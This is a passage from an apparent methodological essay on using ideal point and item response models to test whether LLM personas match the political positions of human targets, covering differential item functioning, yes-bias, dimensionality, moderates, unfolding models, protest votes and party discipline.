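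The personas aren't independent evidence either, because they share the response tendencies of one underlying model. Adding a thousand more personas makes the item estimates look more precise but doesn't show how another model or a person would respond. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, warn more generally that simple pooling gives biased estimates when the datasets differ in their number of observations and how informative they are.

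The fixed-item design is the right default for measuring fidelity because the targets are human, so human answers should determine what the scale means. It requires enough people who have answered the same items. A joint design makes sense when the items have passed tests for equal functioning, because the extra respondents then make the estimates more precise. It also makes sense when neither group has a better claim to define the scale, as with two chambers of a legislature. If the human sample is too small for a fixed-item design, the analyst can use a joint design and give the models less weight to limit their influence.

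Meisels and colleagues offer a way to avoid pooling. They take positions that researchers have already estimated from different sources, compute the distance between each pair of politicians in each source, and look for one map that best preserves those distances. Shifts, stretches and rotations of the original scales don't affect the result. Comparing distances could show whether personas stand in the same arrangement as their targets, but not whether they had all moved left by the same amount, because that would leave every distance unchanged.

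### Whether an item means the same to people and models

Both designs assume that a person and a model at the same position have the same probability of saying yes to an item. If the probabilities differ, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). Lewis and Tausanovitch point out that identical wording doesn't prevent DIF. A survey respondent may know only the two lines that describe a bill, while a language model may have been trained on the whole debate and the final vote tally.

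Several tests are available.

- **Compare the items.** Estimate c and β separately for people and models, convert them to one scale, and check whether they differ by more than chance. The psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed a test of this kind in the 1970s.
- **Compare the fit.** Fit one model in which both groups share the item values and another in which the values may differ. If sharing costs a lot of fit, the assumption is wrong for some of the items.
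- **Swap the items.** Place everyone with the values estimated from people, then with those estimated from models, and see whether the positions change.
- **Use subsets.** Estimate the gap D from different sets of items, such as economic and social ones, or leave out one bridging item at a time. A gap that depends heavily on a few items is poor evidence about overall position.

All but the last need many models or personas with varied positions, because an analyst can't estimate an item's cutpoint from a single respondent. With only one persona, the analyst can only check whether its whole record is improbable given the human items, as Persona B's was.

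These tests detect differences that vary from item to item. They can also miss a difference that amounts to one shift and stretch of the whole scale, because it looks like a difference in positions. With enough data, however, they can detect a difference in randomness. If models answer with half as much randomness as people, every discrimination β doubles while the cutpoints stay the same. Stretching the scale by a factor of 2 would explain the discriminations but not the unchanged cutpoints.

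With persona models, DIF is partly evidence about fidelity. Suppose 70% of people near the centre support a carbon tax, but 95% of personas near the centre do. The wording may affect the model differently from people, or the model may misrepresent what centrists think of carbon taxes. Asking the question in several ways helps to distinguish these explanations, because the gap should persist across wordings if the model is wrong about centrists.

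### Voters and legislators on one scale

Political scientists have argued about these assumptions mostly in studies of whether legislators represent their voters. Lewis and Tausanovitch tested the assumptions on two datasets. In the first, from earlier work by Stephen Jessee, survey respondents read short descriptions of up to 27 real Senate votes and said how they would have voted. From the second, Bafumi and Herron's, they used 8,219 respondents, 629 elected officials and 17 questions linking the two groups. For each dataset, they compared a model that treated the bridging items as the same for both groups with one that let them differ. The table shows the share of bridging-item answers each model predicted correctly.

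| Data | Group | Items may differ | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Senate votes | Senators | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| 27 Senate votes | Survey respondents | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Bafumi and Herron | Elected officials | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| Bafumi and Herron | Survey respondents | 82.0% | 81.9% |

Nearly all the loss was among the politicians. There were far more respondents, so the shared items fitted them well and the politicians poorly. A joint design with far more personas than people could likewise fit the people poorly.

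The statistical tests overwhelmingly rejected shared items in both datasets. But with such large samples, even a trivial difference can lead to rejection, so Lewis and Tausanovitch also asked how much the differences mattered. In the Senate data, forcing the items to be the same reduced fit about as much as moving every senator half a standard deviation from their estimated place, or almost doubling the senators' spread. Someone who accepts the loss of fit from shared items therefore has no statistical reason to rule out either of those changes. In Bafumi and Herron's data, shifting the legislators by a quarter of a standard deviation, or doubling or halving their spread, reduced fit no more than forcing the items to be the same did. Errors of that size could easily change who looks closer to the voters.

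Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warned that the standard joint method can go badly wrong, and introduced the swapping test. But on a 2008 survey with eight bridging items, the test gave voters much the same positions whether the item values came from voters, the House or the Senate. So joint scaling of voters and legislators can work, depending on the items and respondents.

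The answer can also differ within one electorate. Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2023), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, reanalysed the same survey of 32,800 people with a method that groups respondents by how the items work for them. They concluded that 73% of the voters shared the legislators' item values. Older people and those more interested in politics were more likely to be in the legislators' group, and Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely.

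The 73% is less certain than it looks. The method put 48% of voters directly into the legislators' group, and Shiraito and colleagues added two more groups because those groups' discrimination parameters correlated strongly with the legislators'. Shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation, so a strong correlation can't establish that people in the merged groups are on the same scale. Two standard measures of fit also gave conflicting results on whether the data needed separate groups at all. Still, the result suggests checking persona test items separately for politically engaged targets and for targets who rarely think about politics, as a precaution.

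In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 psychological questionnaires designed for people. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores, across subjects as different as empathy and the need for certainty. It partly reflected how readily a model attributes inner experiences to itself, and partly how socially desirable the answers were. The questionnaires didn't cover policy, but the study is a good reason not to assume that a questionnaire validated on people measures the same thing in models. A persona prompt may remove some of this problem, because models told to answer as a typical human disagreed less with each other on some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy.

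### People who use a rating scale differently

Many surveys ask people to place themselves and well-known politicians on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). One person's 5 may be another person's 6. Aldrich and McKelvey proposed a correction in 1977, which treats each person's ratings as a shifted and stretched version of the true positions:

rating = a + b × true position + error

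Each person has their own a and b. Because everyone rates the same politicians, the analyst can estimate a and b along with the politicians' positions, then remove the distortion from each person's self-rating. Suppose three parties stand at −1, 0 and 1.

| | Left party | Centre party | Right party | Self | a | b | Corrected self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
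| Persona | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The persona gives the same self-rating as its target, but it places all three parties in the upper half of the scale. A 5 therefore puts the persona at the centre party's position, but puts the target halfway between the centre and right parties. *Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* updates the correction to overcome some shortcomings of the original estimation method.

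The correction assumes that everyone perceives the politicians the same way and differs only in how they use the scale. That is doubtful for personas of partisans. If a Republican voter really believes that the Democratic Party is far to the left, a faithful persona should reproduce that belief, but the correction may remove it as if it were only a difference in scale use.

Anchoring vignettes relax the assumption. A vignette briefly describes an imaginary person, such as one who wants to double spending on public housing and pay for it with a tax on large fortunes. Everyone rates the same description, so differences in those ratings are more likely to come from how people use the scale. The analyst can then adjust for scale use without assuming that people agree about real politicians. *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* combines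 vignettes with the Aldrich-McKelvey model and finds that differing scale use does not account for most of the variation in Americans' ideology ratings. Removing all of that variation would discard real disagreement. Using vignettes still requires assuming that people and personas understand the description in the same way, but a short text about housing policy leaves less room for disagreement than a famous politician does.

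### How yes-bias moves an estimate

A yes-or-no question has no scale points to stretch, but some respondents say yes more readily than others. Yes-bias is a tendency to approve whatever is proposed, and researchers have measured it in personas tested on real votes. Suppose it adds a constant δ to the quantity inside the logistic function on every item. Then

P(yes) = logistic(β(θ − c) + δ) = logistic(β((θ + δ/β) − c))

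The biased persona answers exactly like an unbiased one at θ + δ/β. If every item has β = 2 and δ = 1, the estimate moves by 0.5. The persona says yes 73% of the time to an item whose cutpoint is at θ, where an unbiased one would say yes half the time. If yes is always the conservative answer, a perfectly faithful persona with this bias looks 0.5 too conservative, which equals the entire tolerance of τ = 0.5.

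None of the DIF tests would detect this bias. It lowers every cutpoint by 0.5 for the personas, which in the statistical model is equivalent to moving the personas 0.5 to the right.

The remedy is to balance the items, so that yes is the conservative answer to about half of them and the liberal answer to the rest. For items with different discriminations, a small bias moves the estimate by approximately

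δ × Σβp(1 − p) / Σβ²p(1 − p)

where both sums run over the items and p is the probability of a yes without the bias. Liberal proposals have a negative β, so they pull the top sum towards zero, while the bottom sum, the total information, is always positive. With equal numbers of items at β = 2 and β = −2, all with cutpoints at the persona's position, the shift is exactly zero.

Equal numbers of liberal and conservative proposals don't guarantee this on their own. If a persona is at 0, the conservative proposals' cutpoints are at 0 and the liberal proposals' cutpoints are at 1, the persona would already support most of the liberal proposals, so the bias would change fewer of those answers. With δ = 1, the estimate still moves by about 0.2 in the conservative direction. The items need to be balanced in how much information they give about the persona as well as in their direction.

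Balanced items keep yes-bias from distorting the estimated position, but individual answers can still be wrong, as Persona B's were. They also let the analyst estimate each persona's yes-bias δ along with its position θ, because position pushes answers to liberal and conservative proposals in opposite directions, while yes-bias pushes them in the same direction. Researchers can write survey questions of both kinds. For past roll calls, they can choose some votes where yes was the liberal side and others where it was the conservative side.

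## How many dimensions political positions need

When the households' votes on dogs don't follow their order on spending, the analyst must either add a second dimension or treat much of the voting on dogs as noise. With one dimension, a persona can get those votes badly wrong even though its gap D from the target is zero.

### Counting dimensions

The simplest way to test how many dimensions are needed is to fit the model with one, then two, then three, and compare how many votes each version classifies correctly. But lopsided votes inflate this count, just as they inflate the agreement rate.

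Proportional reduction in error (PRE) compares the model's errors with those of someone who guesses that everyone votes with the majority. That person's errors equal the size of the minority, so

PRE = (minority votes − model's errors) / minority votes

Suppose the model makes 8 errors on a 60–40 vote and 8 on a 90–10 vote. It classifies 92% of the choices correctly on both votes, but its PRE is 0.8 on the close vote and 0.2 on the lopsided one. The aggregate version, APRE, sums the numerators and denominators separately over all votes, which gives (32 + 2)/(40 + 10) = 0.68.

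Another method starts from the correlations between items. Suppose the households answer two questions about money and two about pets, and the correlation is 0.6 between questions on the same subject and 0.1 between questions on different subjects. The first eigenvalue is the variation that the best weighted combination of answers captures, measured in units of one item's variation. Each later eigenvalue is the variation captured by the best combination uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here the eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 4, the number of items. A common rule is to keep dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, which gives two here. If the correlation between subjects rises to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 2.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the rule gives only one dimension.

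Other analysts plot the eigenvalues in order and look for the bend where the curve flattens, or keep only those larger than the eigenvalues of random data. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, point out that choosing the number of dimensions is still a judgment, because extra dimensions can always account for more of the votes. With 101 legislators, 100 dimensions would account for every vote.

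Held-out votes offer some protection against adding dimensions that only fit noise. The analyst hides perhaps a tenth of the answers, scattered across people and items, estimates the model from the rest, and predicts the hidden ones. A dimension that fits only noise won't improve those predictions. This is the most relevant test for persona models, since their users want answers to questions the target hasn't been asked.

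### One dimension in Congress

Over the history of the US Congress, one dimension classifies about 83% of individual votes correctly, and adding a second raises the figure only to 85%. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) analysed the record from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension and a second that was significant at times.

The main dimension corresponds roughly to left and right on economic matters. The second has captured important conflicts that did not follow that division, first over slavery, then over whether silver as well as gold should back the currency, and in the twentieth century over civil rights. Since about 1987 the second dimension has added little to the overall fit, though it still picked up splits within the parties over abortion and guns in the 1990s. In 1991, for instance, a House vote on waiting periods for handguns divided both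 parties.

These figures may mean that legislators' opinions on different issues go together, but Aldrich and colleagues show that party polarisation could produce the same figures even if they didn't. They simulated legislatures of 101 members with between 1 and 20 separate issue dimensions. The members belonged to two parties whose average positions differed on up to four of the dimensions, and each legislature held 525 votes on randomly generated proposals, not counting votes that were close to unanimous.

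When the parties had the same average position, a single dimension fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was between one and three. When the averages were three standard deviations apart, the fit statistics fell within the real Senate's range whether there was one true dimension or fifteen. In the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, the party averages were about three or four standard deviations apart.

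Suppose members' positions vary along fifteen independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each party, and the party averages are four standard deviations apart on four of them. The line joining the two averages then accounts for 17 of the 31 units of variance, or 55%. If the averages were the same, any line would account for only 1 unit of 15. Within each party, members' views still vary independently on all fifteen dimensions, but the separation means that most votes divide members largely by party.

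Within each party all fifteen dimensions still matter equally, so Aldrich and colleagues also scaled the parties separately. In the simulations, this indicated the true number of dimensions well at any level of polarisation. In the Senate of 1945–2010, scaling the parties separately showed no trend towards fewer dimensions, although scaling all senators together showed a steep one. They conclude that the parties moved apart while the underlying conflicts stayed about as complex.

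One weakness of this evidence is that the diversity within each simulated party does not change as the parties move apart. If real senators of the same party have become more alike, noise would account for a larger share of their remaining disagreements, which would also make one dimension fit worse within a party.

Studies of particular policy areas, however, also find evidence of additional dimensions. *Dimensions, issues, and bills* (Crespin and Rohde, 2010) divided House votes on the annual spending bills by subject to see whether each subject put the members in the same order, and found evidence of more dimensions than the full record suggests. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* (Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, 2016) found that several dimensions are the norm for most major bills and policy areas in both chambers. In the Confederate Congress, which had no strong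 parties, members' votes had little of the stable, low-dimensional structure found in the US Congress.

Party can't fully explain why one dimension fits legislators' votes well, because legislators also keep fairly consistent positions relative to colleagues in their own party. But a good one-dimensional fit doesn't show that legislators think along one dimension, since the fit depends on which issues divide the parties and which bills leaders bring to a vote. Civil rights and abortion, for example, both moved onto the main dimension after the parties took opposite sides on them.

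A single θ estimated from all votes mostly tests whether a senator's persona has the right party. A harder test uses only the votes that split that party and compares the persona with the senator's party colleagues. This test can't place Democrats and Republicans on one scale, but testing one senator's persona doesn't require that.

### Middling scores among citizens

Citizens have no party whips, and their answers show much less constraint than legislators' answers do. Constraint is the extent to which a person's answer on one issue predicts their answers on others. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimated that a single dimension accounts for 55% of the variation in state legislators' answers to policy questions, but only 15% among citizens asked about the same issues.

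With so little constraint, most people mix liberal and conservative answers and score near the middle. The score doesn't show what kind of mixture they gave. In this example, positions run from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right), and each yes-or-no question separates the left half of the scale from the right half.

| Person | Taxes on the wealthy | Abortion | Yes-or-no answers | Single θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
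| Ana | −3 | 3 | Liberal, conservative | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | −3 | Conservative, liberal | 0 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | Liberal, conservative | 0 |

Ana and Ben disagree as strongly as possible on both issues but have the same θ. Of the three, most people would call only Carla a moderate, and her yes-or-no answers are identical to Ana's.

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that many citizens with middling scores resemble Ana and Ben more than Carla. He offered Americans seven concrete policies on each of twelve issues. Options 3 and 5 matched the typical Democratic and Republican positions, option 4 lay between them, and the two options at each end went further than nearly all of that side's members of Congress. On the typical issue, about 45% of people chose one of the four outer options and 18% chose the middle one. But when he averaged each person's answers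 across issues, most averages were close to 4.

He also estimated each person's θ from 21 separate yes-or-no questions. People with middle scores were no more likely than people with extreme scores to choose moderate policies.

People evidently hold lasting opinions on single issues that their general position doesn't predict, so survey error alone doesn't explain the weak correlations between issues. Broockman asked 515 people the same questions twice, about two months apart. If answers reflected only one underlying ideology and error, an answer about guns should predict a later answer about guns no better than it predicts one about taxes, provided the questions are about equally noisy. The average correlation over time was 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different issues.

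### How many people are true centrists

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, accept that middling scores can come from different kinds of people, and try to separate the kinds with a mixture model. It gives each respondent a probability of belonging to one of three types, which differ in how they answer a yes-or-no question:

- **One-dimensional:** P(yes) = logistic(β(θ − c)), the usual ideal point model.
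- **Idiosyncratic:** P(yes) = λ, where λ varies between questions but is the same for everyone of this type.
- **Inattentive:** P(yes) = 0.5 on every question.

The model calculates how probable a person's full set of answers would be under each type and weights each probability by how common that type is. Across 285,485 responses to surveys from 2010 to 2018, it estimated that 72.8% of Americans were one-dimensional, 20.7% idiosyncratic and 6.5% inattentive. Fowler and colleagues count the middle third of the one-dimensional group as moderates, which is about a quarter of all Americans.

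They checked the result with two questions from a survey of 133 policy items, one on abolishing the minimum wage and one on raising it to $15 an hour. A centrist should reject both, and the people the model had classified as moderates were the most likely to do so. On other questions left out of the estimation, these moderates were also less likely than liberals or conservatives to take positions shared by under 35% of the public. This contradicts Broockman's finding, though an unpopular position isn't always an extreme one.

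In a reply also called *"Moderates"*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the 72.8% is largely a product of the model's design. Everyone in the idiosyncratic group has to share one set of probabilities λ, so that group is a single point in the space of opinions, while the one-dimensional group is a line. People who fit neither description well are usually closer to the line. If the point is near economically conservative, socially liberal people such as Ben, the model will probably classify people with Ana's views as one-dimensional, and as moderates because they are closest to the middle of the line.

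To see how large the error could be, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 people answering five questions in each of fifteen policy areas. For a third of them, views in one area were unrelated to views in the others. For another third, ideology determined half of the variation in their views, and for the rest it determined all of it. In each group, 33% of the true views on issues were moderate.

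| Simulated group | Classified as one-dimensional | Classified as moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated views in each area | 75% | 44% |
| Half determined by ideology | 88% | 24% |
| Fully determined by ideology | 94% | 18% |

The people with no overall ideology were the most likely to end up as "moderates". In another simulation, Broockman and Lauderdale made all the respondents one type but kept the correlations between questions found in the real surveys. The mixture model still put about the same share of respondents in the one-dimensional group as it had in the real data.

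That result is hard to rebut. If the model sorts people into three types in about the usual proportions even when only one type exists, we can't use its proportions to estimate how many Americans are true centrists. The minimum-wage check still suggests that the people it classifies as moderates include a good number of Carlas. But an analyst can't use yes-or-no questions on separate issues to distinguish Carla from Ana without already assuming that one dimension explains their answers.

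### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

Graded answers from the same people on two occasions make that assumption unnecessary. Lauderdale and colleagues reanalysed Broockman's surveys with a model that splits person i's answer on issue j at time t into three parts:

answer = βⱼθᵢ + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

The term βⱼθᵢ is what the person's general position predicts. The deviation νᵢⱼ is the person's lasting departure from that prediction on one issue, such as a conservative's support for abortion rights. The rest, εᵢⱼₜ, changes from one occasion to the next. On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation between people, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

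These shares also explain Broockman's correlations. Ideology and idiosyncrasy both carry over when people answer the same question again, so the expected correlation is about 0.55, and he found 0.56. Only ideology connects their answers on different issues, so the expected correlation between those is about 0.14, and he found 0.13.

The shares varied by issue and by person. Medicare, taxes, social security and health care were the most ideological issues. Views on immigration and marijuana were stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's other views, while opinions about unions were both unstable and unideological. Ideology accounted for 23% of the variation among people who knew more about politics and 12% among those who knew less. A persona model that has learned about politics mostly from committed partisans could easily make an uninterested voter's views more consistent than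 they really are.

Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share to 24% and left instability unchanged, so nearly a third of the variation was still idiosyncratic. The estimates also depend on the answer scale. When Lauderdale and colleagues kept only the direction of change that people wanted, ideology's share rose from 14% to 20%, because people's views on the direction of a policy are more stable than their views on how far it should go. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) go further, arguing in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion.

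Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2026), in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, use British panel data to show that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and significantly shape people's political choices. A persona that leaves out these opinions therefore lacks some of the views that influence its target's choices.

### When to replace the single score

The three shares give a rough estimate of how well a persona can predict a person's answers from θ alone. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution, each yes-or-no question divides the public in half, and every issue has the average shares. If the persona's prediction and the person's underlying answer have a correlation of r, they fall on the same side with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The value of r is √0.14 for a persona given only θ, √0.55 for one also given every lasting deviation, and 0.55 when the person's own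 earlier answer is used as the prediction.

| Source of the prediction | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| The person's exact θ | 62% |
| The person's own answer two months earlier | 69% |
| The person's θ and all lasting deviations | 77% |

The perfect persona predicts a person's answer better than the person's own earlier answer does, because the earlier answer contains noise and the persona's prediction doesn't. More than half of the possible improvement over a coin toss comes from the person's deviations from what θ predicts, and a test based only on θ can't detect whether the persona reproduces them.

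In the extreme case, a persona of Ana could give all of Ben's answers. Its gap D would be zero and its agreement rate would also be zero. With a yes-or-no item, the analyst can represent this by adding a deviation to the usual model:

P(yes) = logistic(β(θ − c) + ν)

The deviation ν enters the formula in the same place as the yes-bias δ, but it takes a different value for each person and issue. Suppose yes is the conservative answer to both questions, θ and both cutpoints are 0, and Ana's deviations are −2 on taxes and 2 on abortion. Her probabilities of saying yes are 12% and 88%. The persona's deviations are 2 and −2, so its probabilities are the reverse. The fidelity measure can then be the gap on each issue:

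Gⱼ = βⱼ(θ(persona) − θ(target)) + νⱼ(persona) − νⱼ(target)

Here G is 4 on taxes and −4 on abortion. D reflects only the average of these, which is zero, but the average absolute gap is 4.

To estimate ν, the analyst needs several questions on each issue, or the target's answers to the same questions on two occasions. With only one answer per issue, a lasting deviation looks the same as a passing error.

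A separate scale for each issue is the clearest solution when there are enough questions. At β = 2, four questions with cutpoints at a person's position give a standard error of 0.5, so that precision on twelve issues would require at least 48 such questions. Even then, the gap between persona and target on any one issue would have a standard error of about 0.7. Graded answers help, and they are essential if the test has to distinguish Ana from Carla.

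With fewer questions, the model with deviations is better. It treats each ν as a draw from a distribution centred on zero, so the estimate for an issue with little data stays close to what θ predicts. The drawback, as with a prior on θ, is that a short test makes the persona look more faithful than it is.

A single θ is still reasonable for comparing legislators in a polarised chamber or checking whether a model moves its personas to the left on average. But it is a poor basis for judging an agent that will vote on behalf of an ordinary citizen, whose views on immigration may be almost unrelated to their views on tax.

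## Where ideal point methods misplace legislators

A single θ describes members of a polarised legislature better than it describes ordinary citizens, but it can still badly misplace individual members. In mid-2019, NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat and a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, to the right of 86% of House Democrats. Testing a persona of her against that score would have meant comparing it with the wrong position.

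### When both ends vote against the middle

In the standard model, the probability of a yes vote either always rises or always falls as θ increases. If most Democrats vote yes and many Republicans vote no, each no vote counts as evidence that the legislator is further right. In February 2019 the House voted 300 to 128 for a spending bill that averted a government shutdown. Conservative Republicans opposed it because it had no money for a border wall. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, known as the Squad, also voted no. Liberal critics of the bill complained that it did too little to cut immigration detention. The standard model can't distinguish opposition from the left from opposition from the right, so votes like this pull the Squad's estimated positions towards those of the Republicans.

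Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle*, use an unfolding model, in which people support a proposal that is close to them and oppose one that is too far away in either direction. It starts from four hidden responses: no from the left, yes from the left, yes from the right and no from the right. The record shows only yes or no, so the model adds the two probabilities for each. For a yes-or-no vote, their general formula simplifies to

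P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βh)(e^(βx) + e^(−βx) − 1)), with x = θ − m

The probability of a yes peaks at m and falls to one half at a distance of roughly h. With β = 2 and h = 1, it is 0.88 at m, 0.53 one unit away on either side and 0.12 two units away.

Far to the right of m, the formula is almost the same as a standard logistic curve with its cutpoint at m + h. The unfolding model can therefore represent an ordinary left-right vote as one whose peak lies to the left of nearly every member, which is why it does little harm when the standard model is correct. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 people casting 400 votes under the standard model, and the two methods' positions correlated at 0.997. They also simulated voting along two dimensions, and the unfolding positions still correlated at 0.99 with NOMINATE's first dimension, so a second dimension doesn't generally show up as opposition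 from both ends.

On 472 House votes from the first half of 2019, the unfolding model placed the Squad as by far the most liberal members. It classified 95.3% of all votes correctly, against 95.2% for one-dimensional NOMINATE. The gap was larger for the Squad's votes, at 98.1% against 96.5%, and larger still for their votes on the final passage of bills, at 95.5% against 88.8%. An analyst who looked only at the overall fit would miss NOMINATE's poorer fit for the Squad.

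The drawback is that a single "no" vote can now be evidence of either of two opposite positions. The likelihood has several peaks, and a simulation can get stuck on the wrong one. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery run several simulations in parallel, some of which move more freely between peaks, and let them exchange values. A long voting record usually shows which end of the scale a member belongs to, but a twenty-question persona test might not. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) offers a more flexible family of models that allows both kinds of curve. It fitted votes in the House and the Supreme Court better than various alternatives, even after a penalty for complexity.

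Whether a persona copies this behaviour may depend on how the question is worded. Answering "Do you prefer this bill to current law?" means comparing two options, as in the standard model. But a left-wing persona can answer no to "Do you support this bill?" because the bill doesn't go far enough. A persona of Ocasio-Cortez could answer the first question exactly as she would and still contradict her recorded vote. If the persona reproduces her votes, the standard model will misplace both of them by the same amount. The gap D will then be zero, but a persona of a much more moderate Democrat could get the same θ.

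### Protest votes

The unfolding model treats a no vote from the left as evidence of a left-wing position. In *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) treat some of these votes as tactics that the estimate should ignore. In November 2021, for example, the six members of the Squad voted against a bipartisan infrastructure bill to keep their leverage over a larger bill on childcare, health care and the climate, so their votes are poor evidence of their views on infrastructure.

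Their model adds a shift γ to the standard one:

P(yes) = Φ(β(θ − c) + γ)

Here Φ is the probit curve, and each γ belongs to one member on one vote. With a free choice of γ for every vote, the model could explain any record at all. The method therefore charges a fixed penalty of λ²/2 for each γ that isn't zero, however large it is. The computer then repeats four steps until the shifts stop changing:

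1. Use the member's vote and the current estimates to calculate how strongly the member probably favoured the bill.
2. Update the members' positions, leaving out whatever γ already accounts for.
3. Update each vote's β and c in the same way.
4. Compare the support from step 1 with the support that the member's position predicts. If they differ by more than λ, set γ to the whole difference, and otherwise set it to zero.

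Once γ accounts for the whole difference, the vote no longer affects the member's estimated position. If the penalty grew with the size of γ, the vote would still have some effect. The recommended λ is 3, which under the method's assumptions means expecting about 1.1% of votes to be protests.

Seo and colleagues tested this on simulated voting records with 395 members and 1,455 votes. They chose four Democrats with extreme positions and reversed up to 80 of each one's votes. With 80 reversals, the standard method placed all four more than 0.6 too far to the right, while the robust method's errors stayed within 0.2 in either direction. A version whose penalty grew with the size of γ did about as badly as the standard method. With no reversals, all three gave nearly the same positions. The test favors the robust method, however, because the simulated protest votes are isolated departures from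 a model that is otherwise exactly true.

In real data, the largest changes were also at the extremes. Quantile 0 is the most liberal member of the House, and quantile 1 is the most conservative.

| Member | Congress | Standard method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 2019–20 | 0.475 | 0.032 |
| Pramila Jayapal | 2019–20 | 0.245 | 0.002 |
| Matt Gaetz | 2019–20 | 0.696 | 0.926 |
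| Thomas Massie | 2019–20 | 0.755 | 0.989 |
| Cori Bush | 2021–22 | 0.486 | 0.005 |

The correction matters much less for the House as a whole. Estimates of the distance between the party medians changed by 1.6% to 4.2% across seven Congresses, and the median member's position barely changed. Researchers need to account for protest votes when they study individual personas, but could probably ignore them when they study a simulated legislature's average.

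The method flagged nine of thirteen votes already documented as likely Squad protests. On the other four, enough other members had also voted unpredictably that the Squad didn't stand out. It would be more worrying if the method discarded a sincere but surprising vote, such as one from a progressive who agrees with libertarians about surveillance. Mathematically, γ occupies the same place as the lasting deviation ν on a single issue, so one vote can't show which is at work. The new positions match the members' reputations, but removing votes that don't fit tends to make anyone look more consistent.

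A persona might share a rebel's views but not cast protest votes. In a hypothetical example, the rebel faces 100 votes on which yes is the liberal side, each with a cutpoint of 0 and β = −2. She favours 95 of the bills but votes no on 15 of those in protest.

| Record | Yes votes | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| The persona, voting on her sincere views | 95 of 100 | −1.47 |
| The rebel, with protests | 80 of 100 | −0.69 |
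| Either of them, without the 15 protest votes | 80 of 85 | −1.39 |

The persona has all her opinions right, yet D is −0.78, well outside the tolerance of 0.5. Dropping the 15 votes from both records brings the gap to zero, but would be a mistake if the persona is meant to predict her votes, since it missed all 15. The fairest report gives the gap with and without the suspected protests, and the agreement rate on those votes separately. To predict protests, a persona would also need information about the circumstances, such as whether the bill was sure to pass and what else the leadership was negotiating.

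### Party pressure

Unlike occasional protests, pressure to vote with the party can affect a member's whole record. Suppose it shifts the quantity inside the logistic function by 1 towards the party's position on every vote, with β = 2 on conservative proposals and −2 on liberal ones. A conservative party's members then look 0.5 too conservative. Yes-bias works similarly, but balancing the items doesn't help here, because the pressure is towards yes on conservative proposals and towards no on liberal ones.

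Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, looked for party pressure that varies between votes. They estimated legislators' positions from lopsided votes, where leaders have little reason to press anyone, and tested whether party still helped to predict close votes after controlling for those positions. They found strong evidence of pressure in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the post-war House it was especially common on procedural votes, and it appeared most often on matters such as the budget, taxes and social security.

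McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, disputed the method. They gave each party its own cutpoint on every House vote from 1947 to 1998, and the fit improved only marginally at best. Part of the dispute was whether lopsided votes locate moderates well enough. Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, replied that voting is random enough that moderates often join the extremists on lopsided votes. They added that their data also included evenly split votes on motions needing a supermajority.

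However, separate cutpoints can only detect pressure that differs from vote to vote. Constant pressure becomes part of θ, and McCarty and colleagues' analysis of members who changed parties showed that discipline does affect the ideal point itself. This effect may be large. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, fitted a model with an explicit role for party leaders and attributed about 65% of the polarisation in congressional voting in 2018 to party discipline.

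A persona built from a senator's votes will probably reproduce the effects of pressure from party leaders without distinguishing them from the senator's convictions. One built from private interviews might not reflect that pressure, and would then look too moderate beside the voting record. Comparing the persona with the senator on votes where leaders left members free to choose would better show whether the persona has the senator's own views.

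### Government against opposition

In the British House of Commons, parties tell their MPs how to vote on about 99% of divisions (recorded votes). The opposition's usual role is to vote against the government, whatever its members think of the bill. Spirling and McLean (2006) showed in *UK OC OK?* that Optimal Classification produces misleading rank orders of MPs under these conditions.

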